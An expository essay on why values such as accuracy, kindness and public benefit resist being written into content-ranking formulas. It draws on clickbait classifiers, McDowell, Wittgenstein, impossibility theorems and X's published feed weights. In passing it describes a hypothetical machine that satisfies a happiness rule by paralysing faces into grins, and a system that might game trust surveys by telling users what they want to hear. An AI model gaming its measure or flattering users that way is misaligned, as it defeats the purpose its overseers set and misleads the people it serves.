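# The limits of codifying accuracy, public benefit and other human values in content-ranking systems

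## What does it mean to codify a value in a ranking system?

A ranking system is software that scores items and puts them in order for a user. Search engines, social media feeds, news apps and video sites use them because they hold far more material than anyone could look through. A recommender system is a ranking system that needs no query. When someone opens YouTube or Facebook, the software ranks items using the person's past behaviour, the content of the items and details such as the time of day.

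Content-ranking systems now shape much of what people read about politics, health and each other, and many critics and a fair number of engineers want them to serve values such as factual accuracy and benefit to society. For a system to serve a value, someone has to codify it, which means stating it as a rule, formula, label or measure that a machine can apply. Philosophers argued over whether rules can capture moral judgement long before ranking systems existed, but the argument is easier to follow with some idea of how engineers try to add a value to one.

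### From candidates to an order

Most large recommenders work in roughly the same way, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives a simplified description. The platform first removes items that break its policies. A fast, crude filter then narrows the remaining items, potentially billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit the user. A slower, more precise model predicts how likely the user is to click on each candidate, like it, reply to it, share it or view it for a long time. The system combines these predictions into one score per item and sorts the items by score. Many platforms then re-rank the selected items, for instance to avoid showing five posts in a row from the same source.

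Engineers call the recorded behaviour (likes, replies, shares, clicks, viewing time) engagement. The score is usually a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (v₁ × s₁) + (v₂ × s₂) + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of response, each s is another signal, such as the credibility of the source, and the w's and v's are weights that people at the company choose or tune. X, formerly Twitter, has published code for a score of this kind. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven major platforms, reports that the full formula often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments.

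The choice of weights can change which article ranks first. Suppose a system counts only clicks, with a weight of 1, and shares, with a weight of 5. Article A has a 30% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a share, so it scores 0.35. Article B has a 10% chance of a click and a 3% chance of a share, so it scores 0.25 and ranks below A. If the system's designers raise the weight on shares to 15, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.55, so B ranks first even though the articles and the reader haven't changed.

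### Values, objectives and proxies

Stray and colleagues define values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", a deliberately wide definition taken from the design literature. It covers what a user wants from an app, what a citizen might want from the press, and what matters mostly to people who never open the app. The version of the paper that Stray, Halevy and colleagues published in 2024 lists 32 values under six themes.

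| Theme | Values |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | usefulness; control; agency, autonomy and efficacy |
| Well-being | well-being; connection; physical health; mental health; community and belonging; recognition; self-expression and authenticity; care, compassion and empathy; self-actualisation and personal growth; inspiration and awe; entertainment |
| Legal and human rights | privacy; freedom of expression; liberty; fairness and equality; accessibility and inclusiveness; transparency and explainability; accountability |
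| Public discourse | accuracy; diversity; knowledge and informativeness; civic engagement; tolerance and constructive discourse |
| Safety | safety and security |
| Societal values | progress; labour; tradition and history; environmental sustainability; duty |

The list draws on four earlier compilations, including a large user study by the BBC, and on a workshop of about 40 people from companies, universities and civil society groups. Nearly all the participants were US-based, so the organisers added material from elsewhere, including African philosophical traditions that stress the bonds between people. They did not present the list as universal. Several of the values also conflict. Free expression can endanger other people, and a system that inferred a user's illness might help that user but intrude on their privacy.

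A ranking system has an objective, the quantity its builders designed it to maximise. Words such as "accuracy" and "public benefit" do not appear in the weighted sum that it uses to score content. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "platforms maximise X" can mean any of four things. X may be a company-wide goal, such as the number of daily users. It may be a team's goal over six to twelve months, measured against a group of users who never received the team's new features. It may be a number used to decide, after a test of a week or two, whether to launch a feature. Or it may be a term in the score itself. A company can therefore include a value in its annual targets without having a term for it in its ranking formula.

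A ranking system's objective nearly always relies on a proxy for the value, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want. Behaviour is the most plentiful source of proxies. Platforms can also ask users directly, as YouTube does when it asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, or pay people to judge items against written guidelines. Surveys reach only a small fraction of the audience, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. These predictions can be weak. One platform at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. Behaviour remains the default proxy. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes modern recommenders as still assuming that what people do is a useful guide to what they want, need or value.

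### How engineers add a value

In *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), Stray, Vendrov and colleagues reviewed cases in which companies changed a recommender to serve some value, and found the same three steps in most of them. In identification, the designers notice a bad outcome and name it. In operationalisation, they choose a concrete procedure for deciding when the named concept applies to an item. In adjustment, they change the system so that users see more or less of the items the procedure selects. Clickbait is the best-documented case, and a relatively easy one because hardly anyone defends it.

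Early recommenders often ranked items by the chance of a click. Headlines that hint at a revelation but withhold it get many clicks, so these systems ranked them higher, where they got still more. Publishers noticed and wrote more of them. *News Feed FYI*, a Facebook announcement (El-Arini and Tang, 2014), defined click-baiting as posting a link with a headline that urges people to click without telling them much about what they will see. In a Facebook survey, 80% of the time people preferred headlines that helped them decide before clicking whether to read on. Facebook had now identified the problem, with a rough definition and a reason to think that clicks were a misleading measure of what people wanted.

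Facebook first tried to measure whether articles satisfied readers by tracking more of their behaviour. If people clicked a link and came straight back, the article had probably disappointed them, so the system began to count dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before returning. It also compared the number of clicks with the number of likes, comments and shares, assuming that people discuss what they find worthwhile. YouTube made a similar change. In 2011 its staff realised that someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on video after video of fans talking in their bedrooms before finding any tennis. YouTube added viewing time to its recommendations in 2012 and accepted an immediate 20% drop in views.

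Both measures capture something real, but dwell time depends on more than satisfaction. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, presented by Kim, Hassan and colleagues in 2014, examined clicks on search results. The usual rule of thumb counted a click as satisfied if the reader stayed for at least 30 seconds. One searcher in the study looked up abdominal aortic aneurysm, spent 55 seconds on a difficult page and, in the assessors' judgement, left dissatisfied. Another wanted to know what to serve with chicken parmesan and found a good answer in 19 seconds. The rule would count the first click as satisfied and the second as dissatisfied. The time a satisfied reader needs varies with the topic, the length of the page and how hard it is to read. *Scoring*, a page from Google's course for developers, also warns that a system built to maximise viewing time may recommend very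 long videos.

The ratio of clicks to shares has a similar weakness, because people may closely read an article about an embarrassing illness but share it with nobody. Both measures also detect a clickbait headline only after some readers have clicked on it.

Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, wrote that Facebook's earlier change had helped but that publishers were still relying on clickbait. The company turned to a classifier, a model that assigns labels to items, usually after training on examples that people have labelled. Facebook staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines using two written tests: whether the headline withheld information needed to understand what the article was about, and whether it exaggerated the article. The system then identified phrases that were common in clickbait headlines and rare in others, much as an email spam filter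 does, and ranked links lower if they came from pages or websites that consistently posted clickbait.

A year later the company revised the procedure again. Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017) reported in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* that detecting withholding and exaggeration separately worked better. The labelled set had grown to hundreds of thousands of headlines, the system now judged single posts as well as whole websites, and by the end of 2018 the company had added ten more languages. Operationalising clickbait also partly meant deciding what counted as clickbait, and the concept had changed since 2014. One of the 2017 examples, "Ginger tea is the secret to everlasting youth", states its claim plainly, so it fits badly under the 2014 definition, which was about withholding.

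Stray and colleagues concluded in 2021 that recommenders with trained classifiers did better against clickbait than those with hand-designed measures alone. They credited the larger amount of human judgement in the labels and the greater flexibility of the models. They gave no side-by-side figures, so this is best read as the view of people who knew the industry. *Stop Clickbait* (2016) is consistent with this view. It contrasts earlier tools that used a fixed list of phrases or websites with a trained detector that reached 93% accuracy. The explanation is plausible in any case, because a reader who labels a headline looks at the headline itself, whereas dwell time records only what happened afterwards.

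Engineers can make the adjustment in three places. They can train the model to limit clickbait as well as predict engagement. They can use the classifier in launch decisions, favoring new features that reduce the amount of clickbait users see. Or they can intervene at serving, when the system assembles a feed, by removing items or moving them down. Google's *Re-ranking*, another page of the developers' course, describes training a clickbait detector, running it on the candidates and removing those it flags. A gentler method subtracts a penalty from the score. If a classifier gives article A in the earlier example a 90% chance of being clickbait and article B a 10% chance, and the system deducts 0.2 times that probability, A falls from 0.35 to 0.17 and B from 0.25 to 0.23, which puts B ahead.

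A value can drop out of a ranking system unnoticed at the launch stage. Facebook kept a random group of users on a formula with fewer quality terms. The most important quality terms were those against clickbait and ad farms. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these users were more active after a month, viewing about 0.4% more items, but less active than everyone else after two years. A team that tested the clickbait penalty for only a few weeks would have concluded that it was bad for business.

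Stray and colleagues criticised industry practice as it stood in 2021. Companies dealt with problems one at a time, often after the damage was widespread. Each round of research, labelling and training took months if not years, and the problems that got attention were those visible to designers and their friends. Adding a social aim no longer always requires task-specific training. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) re-ranked YouTube's suggestions by giving a language model written instructions. They call re-ranking the dominant way of adding social aims. However, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) still describes the values in feeds as a by-product of optimising for engagement.

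### Why removing the bad is not enough

Even if the clickbait classifier were perfect and a second one removed every false claim, the system would still have to rank the remaining items. If 900 of 1,000 candidates survived, a user might look at 20 of them. Stray and colleagues made this point in 2022 in answer to people who had asked why they wrote about values when harms seemed more urgent. A news recommender should not promote falsehoods, but it still has to choose which of the many true stories to put first. Likewise, anyone who says that a feed should not optimise for engagement should also say what it should optimise for.

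Sorting by time is also a choice of objective, since it favours the newest items and the people who post most often. In a 2020 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, moving users to a chronological feed raised the share of "untrustworthy" items they saw by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ordinary feeds in that comparison already contained quality terms, so the result does not show that engagement is a good objective. It does suggest that when a platform stops scoring items, it loses the penalties built into the scores as well as the incentives they create.

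### One claim, a whole feed, a society

The three steps work well for clickbait partly because it is a property of individual items. A rater can judge a headline by itself, and the judgment does not depend on the rest of the feed. The same is true of accuracy, at least in its simplest form. Whether orange juice cures cancer does not depend on what else a user saw that day.

Diversity is a property of sets of items, as Stray and colleagues note, while many recommenders score each item on its own. Ten articles may each be accurate and well written but all take the same party's side, and checking them one at a time won't reveal the problem. Engineers can handle this in re-ranking, where the system compares items with each other, but scoring whole lists is more complicated and takes more computation. To label diversity for a news app that wants to expose readers to several political outlooks,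 Stray and colleagues suggest showing raters a set of articles and asking whether it includes constructive contributions from multiple perspectives.

Other values concern people and institutions well outside the feed. In that example, the purpose of a diverse news feed is to make citizens more tolerant of each other. This assumes that users currently see too little variety and that seeing more would increase tolerance. The evidence on both assumptions was mixed when Stray and colleagues wrote. An engineer could meet every diversity target and leave tolerance unchanged, or even reduce it, since some people respond to opposing views by holding their own more firmly.

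What is good for a society can also differ from what pleases the user. YouTube says some viewers report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but it demotes such videos anyway. The company can at least have a trained evaluator check a video for accuracy, but it has nothing comparable to give an evaluator when the value is tolerance. To find out whether a more diverse feed had made users more tolerant, Stray and colleagues propose surveys of affective polarisation (the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other) and ethnographic research into what being "more tolerant" means to the users themselves.

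## Why might values resist being written down as rules or formulas?

Better measures may one day show whether a feed makes people more tolerant. But many philosophers and some computer scientists think that even with such measures, no rule or formula could fully state a value like tolerance. They have several different reasons, which discussions of feeds often fail to distinguish.

Suppose a platform wants to rank kind comments above unkind ones. One objection to writing rules for kindness is that no finite set covers every case, so some cruel comments will pass and some kind ones will fail. Another is that people disagree about what kindness means. A blunt warning about someone's drinking strikes some readers as kind and others as rude. A third is that kindness can depend on things the platform has no record of, such as what the writer knows. "Say hello to your mum" is a friendly comment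 unless the writer knows that the reader's mother died last week. The last objection, often called Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops tracking a value once a system optimises for it. If warm words raise a comment's rank, people who want attention will add warm words.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Incompleteness: no finite set of rules covers every case | Competent judges keep finding cases where they reject the rule's verdict, however often someone revises it | A fixed rule goes on agreeing with competent judges in new and unusual cases |
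| 2. Disagreement: people differ about what the value means | Informed people still label the same items differently after discussing them | Labels converge once people have the same information and instructions |
| 3. Missing traces: the value leaves no reliable trace in the data the system receives | Items that people judge differently look alike in the data | A model predicts people's considered judgements from the data, for new users and new topics |
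| 4. Decay: a measure stops tracking the value once a system optimises for it | The match between measure and value weakens after the system starts using the measure | The match survives long use, even when publishers know the measure |

A value can face one of these problems without the others. Whether a reader still remembers an article after a year is easy to define, and hardly anyone would dispute the definition, but a platform's data contain little evidence of it. More data might fix that but wouldn't settle a disagreement over kindness. Incompleteness is the hardest of the four problems to test, because a rule that has worked a million times may still fail on the next case, and a failure may only mean that the rule was badly written. The argument for incompleteness is therefore mostly philosophical.

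### McDowell's argument about kindness

The best-known version of the argument that values resist codification is in the philosopher John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and acts for that reason. McDowell counts this sensitivity as knowledge and compares it to perception. He argues that it must be more than a habit of sparing people's feelings, because sometimes somebody else's right matters more and sparing feelings would be wrong. A kind person therefore also has to recognise what fairness requires and, by the same reasoning, what every other virtue requires.

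If knowledge of how to judge rightly could be written down as rules, each right judgement would follow by deduction from a general principle and a fact about the situation. For example, the principle that one should comfort friends in trouble, together with the fact that this friend is in trouble, would imply that one should comfort this friend. McDowell agrees with Aristotle that the best principles of this kind hold only for the most part. However carefully someone drafted the code, in some cases "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".

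The claim that values can't be codified may sound as if it means only that nobody has codified them yet. *Can Machines Act Ethically?* (Ball, Helliwell and Rossi, 2025) also explains a reason to think that a rule must exist. Acting rationally means acting consistently, and it is hard to see how people could keep doing the same thing without following something like a rule. McDowell calls this idea a prejudice and uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following to argue against it.

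Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to "add 2" and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008. If the pupil sincerely thinks this is going on in the same way, nothing written up to 1000 could have revealed the difference, because those numbers fit both the usual understanding of the instruction and the pupil's. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil may take the explanation in an unexpected way too. McDowell thinks we are still right to be confident that people will write 1002 after 1000. In his view, this confidence rests on the responses people share, including their sense of what is similar to what, and not on a mechanism in the mind that contains all the answers in advance. Wittgenstein called this shared background a "form of life".

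If even arithmetic depends on shared responses, a moral judgement is no less rational for depending on them. People who argue over a hard case often end with "You simply aren't seeing it". McDowell thinks there can be a right answer to see without a general formula for it, and that argument can help someone see it without proving it. He rejects the view that there is a right answer only if the speaker has a formula that more effort would bring out.

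McDowell also denies that anyone could write a general ranking of concerns in advance that would settle all conflicts between them. For example, someone who misses a good party to comfort a friend could have dwelt on the party, but sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters. McDowell adds that some considerations silence others altogether. When courage calls for standing firm, a brave person does not count the danger as even a small reason to run away.

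A feed's designers rank concerns before the system processes a given post, by fixing the weights in the sum that orders the feed. Enough predicted clicks can then outweigh a penalty for cruelty. A filter that removes a post regardless of its score comes closer to silencing the other concerns, but somebody has to write the filter in advance too.

McDowell's discussion of rule-following makes a good case that judgement can be rational without a formula, but it does not show that no formula exists. "Add 2", for example, is a formula that a pocket calculator can follow. His other main point, that every moral code runs into exceptions, rests on examples and on long experience with codes. The philosopher Joris Graff (2024), in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, gives a further reason why values resist codification, taken from Martha Nussbaum. A rule can mention only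 features that recur, whereas part of what matters in a friendship is a shared history that happened once. This argument is persuasive about friendship but less so about whether a news app should put a flood warning above a celebrity interview.

### Why more rules don't settle what a rule means

In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) apply Wittgenstein's point about rules to machines. Their "interpretation problem" is that any rule or goal can be read in an unlimited number of ways, some of them valid but unwelcome. They argue that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. A second rule explaining how to read the first would itself need interpreting, and so on without end. In one of their examples, a machine is told to make people happy and given smiling as the sign of happiness, so it paralyses everyone's face into a grin.

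Badea and Artus also give an example from American football. Players invented the "flying wedge", in which the team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule forbade it and it worked very well, but it was dangerous and dull to watch, so the sport banned it. The rules had never mentioned skill or flair, and they suggest that people may not have realised how much they valued these until the wedge threatened them. Legislators similarly close each tax loophole after somebody has used it, and Facebook staff revised their written definition of clickbait as they met headlines that it did not fit.

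Ordinary ranking software applies rules literally. A filter that removes posts containing any of 50 listed words will remove all of them, even those its designers never meant to target. The people who exploit this gap between what designers meant and what they wrote are mostly publishers, who find loopholes as inventively as football players or tax lawyers do. Badea and Artus also argue that a machine is more exposed to the problem the more power it has to affect the world, and they recommend limiting that power to what its moral reasoning can handle. A platform can similarly limit a doubtful rule by letting it move posts down slightly instead of removing them.

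Their main remedy is to give the machine values instead of detailed instructions, and to correct its behaviour repeatedly. Some of these values would depend on people's opinion of the machine. For example, it could check whether it is "being trusted" by asking the people it deals with. For a feed, this replaces the difficulty of writing detailed instructions with the difficulty of measuring trust. The platform would need a survey or some other proxy, and the system might raise the survey score by telling users what they want to hear.

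### Rules that hold other things being equal

One reply to McDowell is that he sets too high a standard for rules. Moral rules may only be claims about what counts for or against an action, other things being equal, an approach philosophers associate with W. D. Ross. Quoting a false claim in order to correct it breaks the rule "Never show a false claim", but it is consistent with "The falsity of a claim counts against showing it", because the value of the correction outweighs the falsity. On this view, a finite list of considerations might capture what a virtuous person knows, and apparent exceptions are cases where one consideration outweighs another.

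The reply succeeds against the idea that a rule must dictate the verdict, and it suits ranking systems well, since a weighted sum has this form. But the list does not supply the weights. If the right weights vary from case to case, somebody needs judgement to set them, and that judgement depends on the kind of knowledge McDowell calls uncodifiable. Some considerations also seem to count against a post in one case and in favour of it in another. The fact that a post will upset readers is usually a reason not to show it, but with a report of a massacre, the upset may be part of the reason to show it. A defender could amend the rule to "upsets readers for no good reason", but then a machine needs rules for what counts as a good reason. Graff makes this point about a healthcare robot deciding whether to tell a patient's family that he has refused his medicine. If the robot is told to check that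 the family is "appropriately concerned", it needs further rules for recognising concern, which people show through tone of voice, frequency of visits and countless other things.

Philosophers still disagree about whether weaker rules can capture morality. *Can Morality Be Codified* examines four kinds of rule-based view and argues that none of them succeeds. A platform can use rules before this debate is settled, because it is not trying to write a complete moral code. If a penalty for false claims improves the feed in 95 cases out of 100 and does little harm in the other five, it is worth having even if McDowell is right.

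### Learning from examples

Another reply is that nobody can state the rules, but machines don't need them. People learn kindness from a few examples and some discussion of the reasons, and neural networks also learn from examples. Some philosophers who doubt moral rules have suggested these networks as a solution. The largest early attempt was Delphi, which researchers trained on 1.75 million human moral judgements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Delphi handled small changes of context better than earlier models, and that many people found its answers to dilemmas intuitive.

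Sceptics were also wrong about driving, which poses a similar problem. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on human skills that nobody can spell out as instructions. The sociologist Harry Collins thought they could never drive in traffic, which he saw as a matter of social knowledge. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic. Dreyfus may have been right that people cannot fully write down how they drive, but a machine can evidently learn a skill that its makers cannot put into words.

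Graff answers that examples raise Wittgenstein's problem again, because any finite set of examples, like any stretch of the series 2, 4, 6, allows indefinitely many continuations. Children continue roughly as adults expect because both share a form of life: a human body, natural reactions such as feeling another's pain, and an upbringing in which "How would you feel if someone did that to you?" makes sense. A network typically gets a label that marks an act as wrong or rates how wrong it is, and may then generalise in ways that no person would. Image classifiers do this when a change too small for people to notice makes them label a panda as a gibbon.

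Graff allows that a network could, in principle, do the right thing often enough, but he argues that we would lack good grounds for relying on it. We decide whether to rely on people by listening to the reasons they offer and watching how they take criticism, and these signs are informative because we share a background with them. For a network, we have only a record of past answers, which cannot rule out that it will continue in a strange way in the next case.

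Graff thinks moral situations are harder for networks to learn than image recognition or language, though he concedes that networks have learned both well even though they seem uncodifiable. A picture or a text is a complete input, he argues, while a moral situation includes sights, sounds and memories that two people share, and no programmer can put all of that into a training example. More training data therefore might not make strange continuations rare enough to ignore.

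This last difference matters less for a ranking system than for a care robot, because a post is a picture or a text. When the moral quality of a post depends on something outside it, such as the death of the reader's mother, Graff's objection becomes that the system may have no trace of that fact. He also wrote that the only way to correct a network is to retrain it, but people can now explain an objection to a language model in ordinary words and ask it for reasons. Graff would question whether a fluent reply shows understanding, but the contrast with human beings is no longer as sharp as he described.

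Researchers have also begun to test models' moral sensitivity without relying on the fluency of their replies. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes giving a model pairs of prompts with the same morally relevant content, one with added distractions, and checking whether it picks out substantially the same moral features in both. This avoids asking one model to grade another, which the paper compares to "having the students mark each other's homework". The test can show that a model's judgements are unstable, but stable judgements can still be wrong. Someone must also decide which changes to a prompt are morally irrelevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that models' moral judgements shift with context, but leaves open which details should shift them and by how much.

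Graff himself thinks machines may work in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity to unique circumstances matters less. Much of what a ranking system does seems to fall within those areas.

### Can anyone test whether a system is ethical?

Delphi's training judgements came mostly from educated people in the United States. Critics objected to this, and to its makers presenting it as a future source of moral judgement when it was a record of what those people had said. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) generalise this complaint, arguing that no benchmark for ethics is possible. A benchmark combines a dataset with a metric to compare a model's answers with those the benchmark's makers consider correct.

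LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The answers describe what people say they would want. One could score a car on how well it matches the average answer, but it would take a further argument to show that the car ought to act that way. Correct answers also presuppose moral facts, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any. Some hold that moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and others hold that they are all false. LaCroix and Luccioni do not take a side, but they say that people who build benchmarks do so without noticing. They add that even if moral facts exist, there are too many rare situations for any dataset to represent, and rare mistakes can do serious harm.

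LaCroix and Luccioni's argument from rare situations proves less than they claim, because it applies equally to driving tests and medical exams, which are incomplete but still useful. Their other points do show that a high score on an ethics benchmark measures agreement with the people who supplied the labels. They therefore recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics", because the word leads people to ask whose values they are. A ranking team can accept this limit by reporting that its classifier agrees with a particular group of raters on what counts as a hateful post, and leaving the choice of raters open to argument. The objection does not apply to accuracy, since whether orange juice cures cancer has a correct answer on any theory of ethics.

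### When accepted principles contradict each other

A formula for the public good faces obstacles besides disagreement. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that principles most people find compelling can be impossible to satisfy together. The proofs come from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The simplest, which Eckersley takes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses only four populations. In it, a welfare level of 100 means a wonderful life, and levels 1 to 3 mean lives barely worth living.

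| Population | Who exists | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 |
| Q | 10 people at 101 and 990 people at 1 | 2,000 |
| R | 1,000 people at 2 | 2,000 |
| S | 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 |

Q is at least as good as P, because making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse. R is at least as good as Q, because it replaces extreme inequality with equality. This holds when the worse-off group is large enough, and we assume that 990 people are enough. S is better than R, because it has the same number of people and all of them are better off. P is at least as good as S, on the principle that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. We assume that P is such a population, though a larger one would give the same result.

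An objective function gives each outcome a number, and higher numbers mean better outcomes. The four comparisons would require:

score(S) > score(R) ≥ score(Q) ≥ score(P) ≥ score(S)

This would make S's score higher than itself, which is impossible, so every objective function must violate at least one of the four principles. Learning the function from human feedback does not avoid this problem if the function still gives each outcome a single number.

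Eckersley recommends that systems making high-stakes decisions be uncertain about their objectives. They could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. In this example's cycle of four comparisons, at least two must stay open, because any three together settle the fourth. Alternatively, a system could give the probability that one outcome is better than another. At least one comparison in the cycle must fail in any consistent ranking, so the probabilities of failure add up to at least 1. With n comparisons, at least one has a probability of failure of 1/n or more, which is 25% here.

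The theorem has limited bearing on ranking posts because it compares whole populations, and a feed does not decide how many people will exist. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between goals such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and notes that work on fairness has already produced some impossibility results. But the population theorem does not show that accuracy and public benefit conflict in this way. It also does not support the view that people have a moral skill that formulas lack, since a human editor who accepted all four principles would face the same contradiction as software.

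The warning about weights does carry over to content ranking. Eckersley writes that a fixed exchange rate between total and average wellbeing might look sensible for today's population but make the average irrelevant if the population became much larger. Likewise, if a platform adds 30 engagement terms to its score, an old accuracy penalty may become too small to matter. A feed also has to put one post first even when its designers can't decide between two. It can choose at random, as long as nobody takes the order to mean that one post is better.

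### What gets lost when information becomes data

A system can serve only what is recorded in its data. In *The Limits of Data*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes meeting researchers who were building AI to make "good art" and had measured how good art was by hours of engagement on Netflix. Nguyen objected that this might select for addictiveness. The researchers replied that they would use a better measure if he could show them a large dataset with one. He thinks such a dataset is very unlikely ever to exist.

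Nguyen's explanation is that institutions want data that many people can collect and that strangers can combine and understand. Everyone therefore has to record the same things in the same way, leaving out whatever only someone familiar with the situation would grasp. Nguyen gives his students both written comments and a letter grade. In the comments, he can respond to what a student was trying to do and refer to hours of shared discussion. The grade leaves all this out, which is why a university can average it with thousands of others and an employer can read it at a glance.

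Land measurement has a similar history. A "hide" was the amount of land needed to support an average family, so assessing one meant knowing the soil, the fish in the rivers and what a drought would do. Measuring in acres gives less information about what land is good for, but a distant official can use it. Societies tended to switch from hides to acres as large, centralised bureaucracies replaced local government. Choosing categories also loses information. The International Classification of Diseases distinguishes falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair and a commode, but puts falls from haystacks and trees together under "other".

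Machine learning has the same gaps, because developers can train a model only on targets that appear in their data. A university can easily train a model to predict which students will graduate, but it has no large dataset showing which of them became wiser or more curious. Likes on posts are similarly limited, and are much closer to letter grades than to written comments.

Nguyen does not want institutions to give up data. He credits public metrics with fighting bias and corruption, and admits that trusting local experts can let corruption in. His argument also allows for degrees of lost context, since data that specialists collect for each other can keep more of it. A measure that loses context can still be useful. The legal limit of 0.08% blood alcohol, one of his own examples, misjudges some drivers because alcohol affects people differently, but it still helps identify who is unfit to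 drive. Nguyen gives good reasons to expect large datasets to miss certain values, but how much they miss of any particular value has to be measured. Language models have also weakened his point that written comments are too unwieldy to combine, since the models can sort thousands of comments in minutes, although someone still has to choose the categories.

He worries most about what he calls value capture, in which people adopt an institution's metric as their own goal. For example, journalists may aim for clicks instead of newsworthiness. This makes it harder to notice when a measure has gone wrong, because the people best placed to see the problem now judge their own work by that measure.

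### Richer models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, accept much of this criticism and conclude that designers need better ways of representing values. One of their main examples is recommenders, where less of what the user wanted remains at each level from user to market. A user wants meaningful connection, the recommender measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue.

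They blame two common methods. One represents what people value as preferences, a ranking of options without reasons. Such a ranking does not distinguish compulsive scrolling from real affection for friends if both lead to the same taps. It also makes a moral disagreement look like a difference in taste. The other method writes values down as plain text, such as an instruction to "be helpful", and relies on a language model to interpret it. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the model could supply them, refuse, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. The instruction does not settle which response is helpful. This is the interpretation problem again. Adding "but be safe" creates new conflicts that are hard to foresee.

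Edelman and colleagues propose an alternative they call thick models of value. These would fix the form a value can take but not its content, much as grammar determines what counts as a sentence but not what people say. They describe four ways to add this structure. A model can restrict what counts as a value, for instance by excluding things people want only as a means, such as wealth. It can require a link to real practices or to moral situations that someone has faced. It can test whether a value meets some basic standard, such as remaining beneficial from many people's points of view. Or it can accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, perhaps by correcting an omission.

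The most developed example is moral graph elicitation, a method from earlier work by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing what to say to her. They might consider whether the words are kind, supportive or compassionate, and people on opposite sides of the abortion debate may well agree on that. They would disagree about what to recommend if asked for their preferences, and would offer slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice" if asked for their principles.

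This is surprisingly close to McDowell's view that a good person's outlook shows itself in which facts they see as important. A record of what people attend to could preserve reasons that a list of preferences leaves out, and it may reduce disagreement that slogans have exaggerated. But the record does not specify which words are compassionate, so a machine applying it would still need the judgement that McDowell thought nobody could codify. A feed would also need a way to identify which posts bring people meaningful connection, which can't be inferred from clicks, however well it is defined. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

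## What does a ranking system register about a post?

Whether a value shows up in a platform's data depends on what the platform records and how its software uses those records. X is the easiest platform to check because it publishes the code for its For You feed, which users see by default when they open the app.

X first released this code on 20 January 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, promised to. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, noted that the release named the user actions the system predicts but not the weight given to each. A far larger release in August added the weights. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, expected people to be "fairly shocked" to see so much of the system, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Several Slashdot readers replied that nobody outside X can confirm that the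 company runs the code it publishes.

### How X scores a post

According to the notes that accompany the code (X, 2026), the system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts by strangers that seem likely to suit the user. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then uses the user's history of likes, replies and other actions to predict how likely they are to take each of many actions on each post. X adapted the transformer from Grok-1, a language model by Musk's company xAI. The January version predicted 15 actions, from liking a post to blocking its author. By August the system made about sixty predictions, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code.

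The score is a weighted sum of these predictions, and X changes the weights often. A user who reads every release of the code reported these in early December 2026:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Sending the post in a direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Liking the post | 0.708 |
| Opening the post and staying at least 10 seconds | 0.385 |
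| Clicking on the post | 0.274 |
| Bookmarking the post | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

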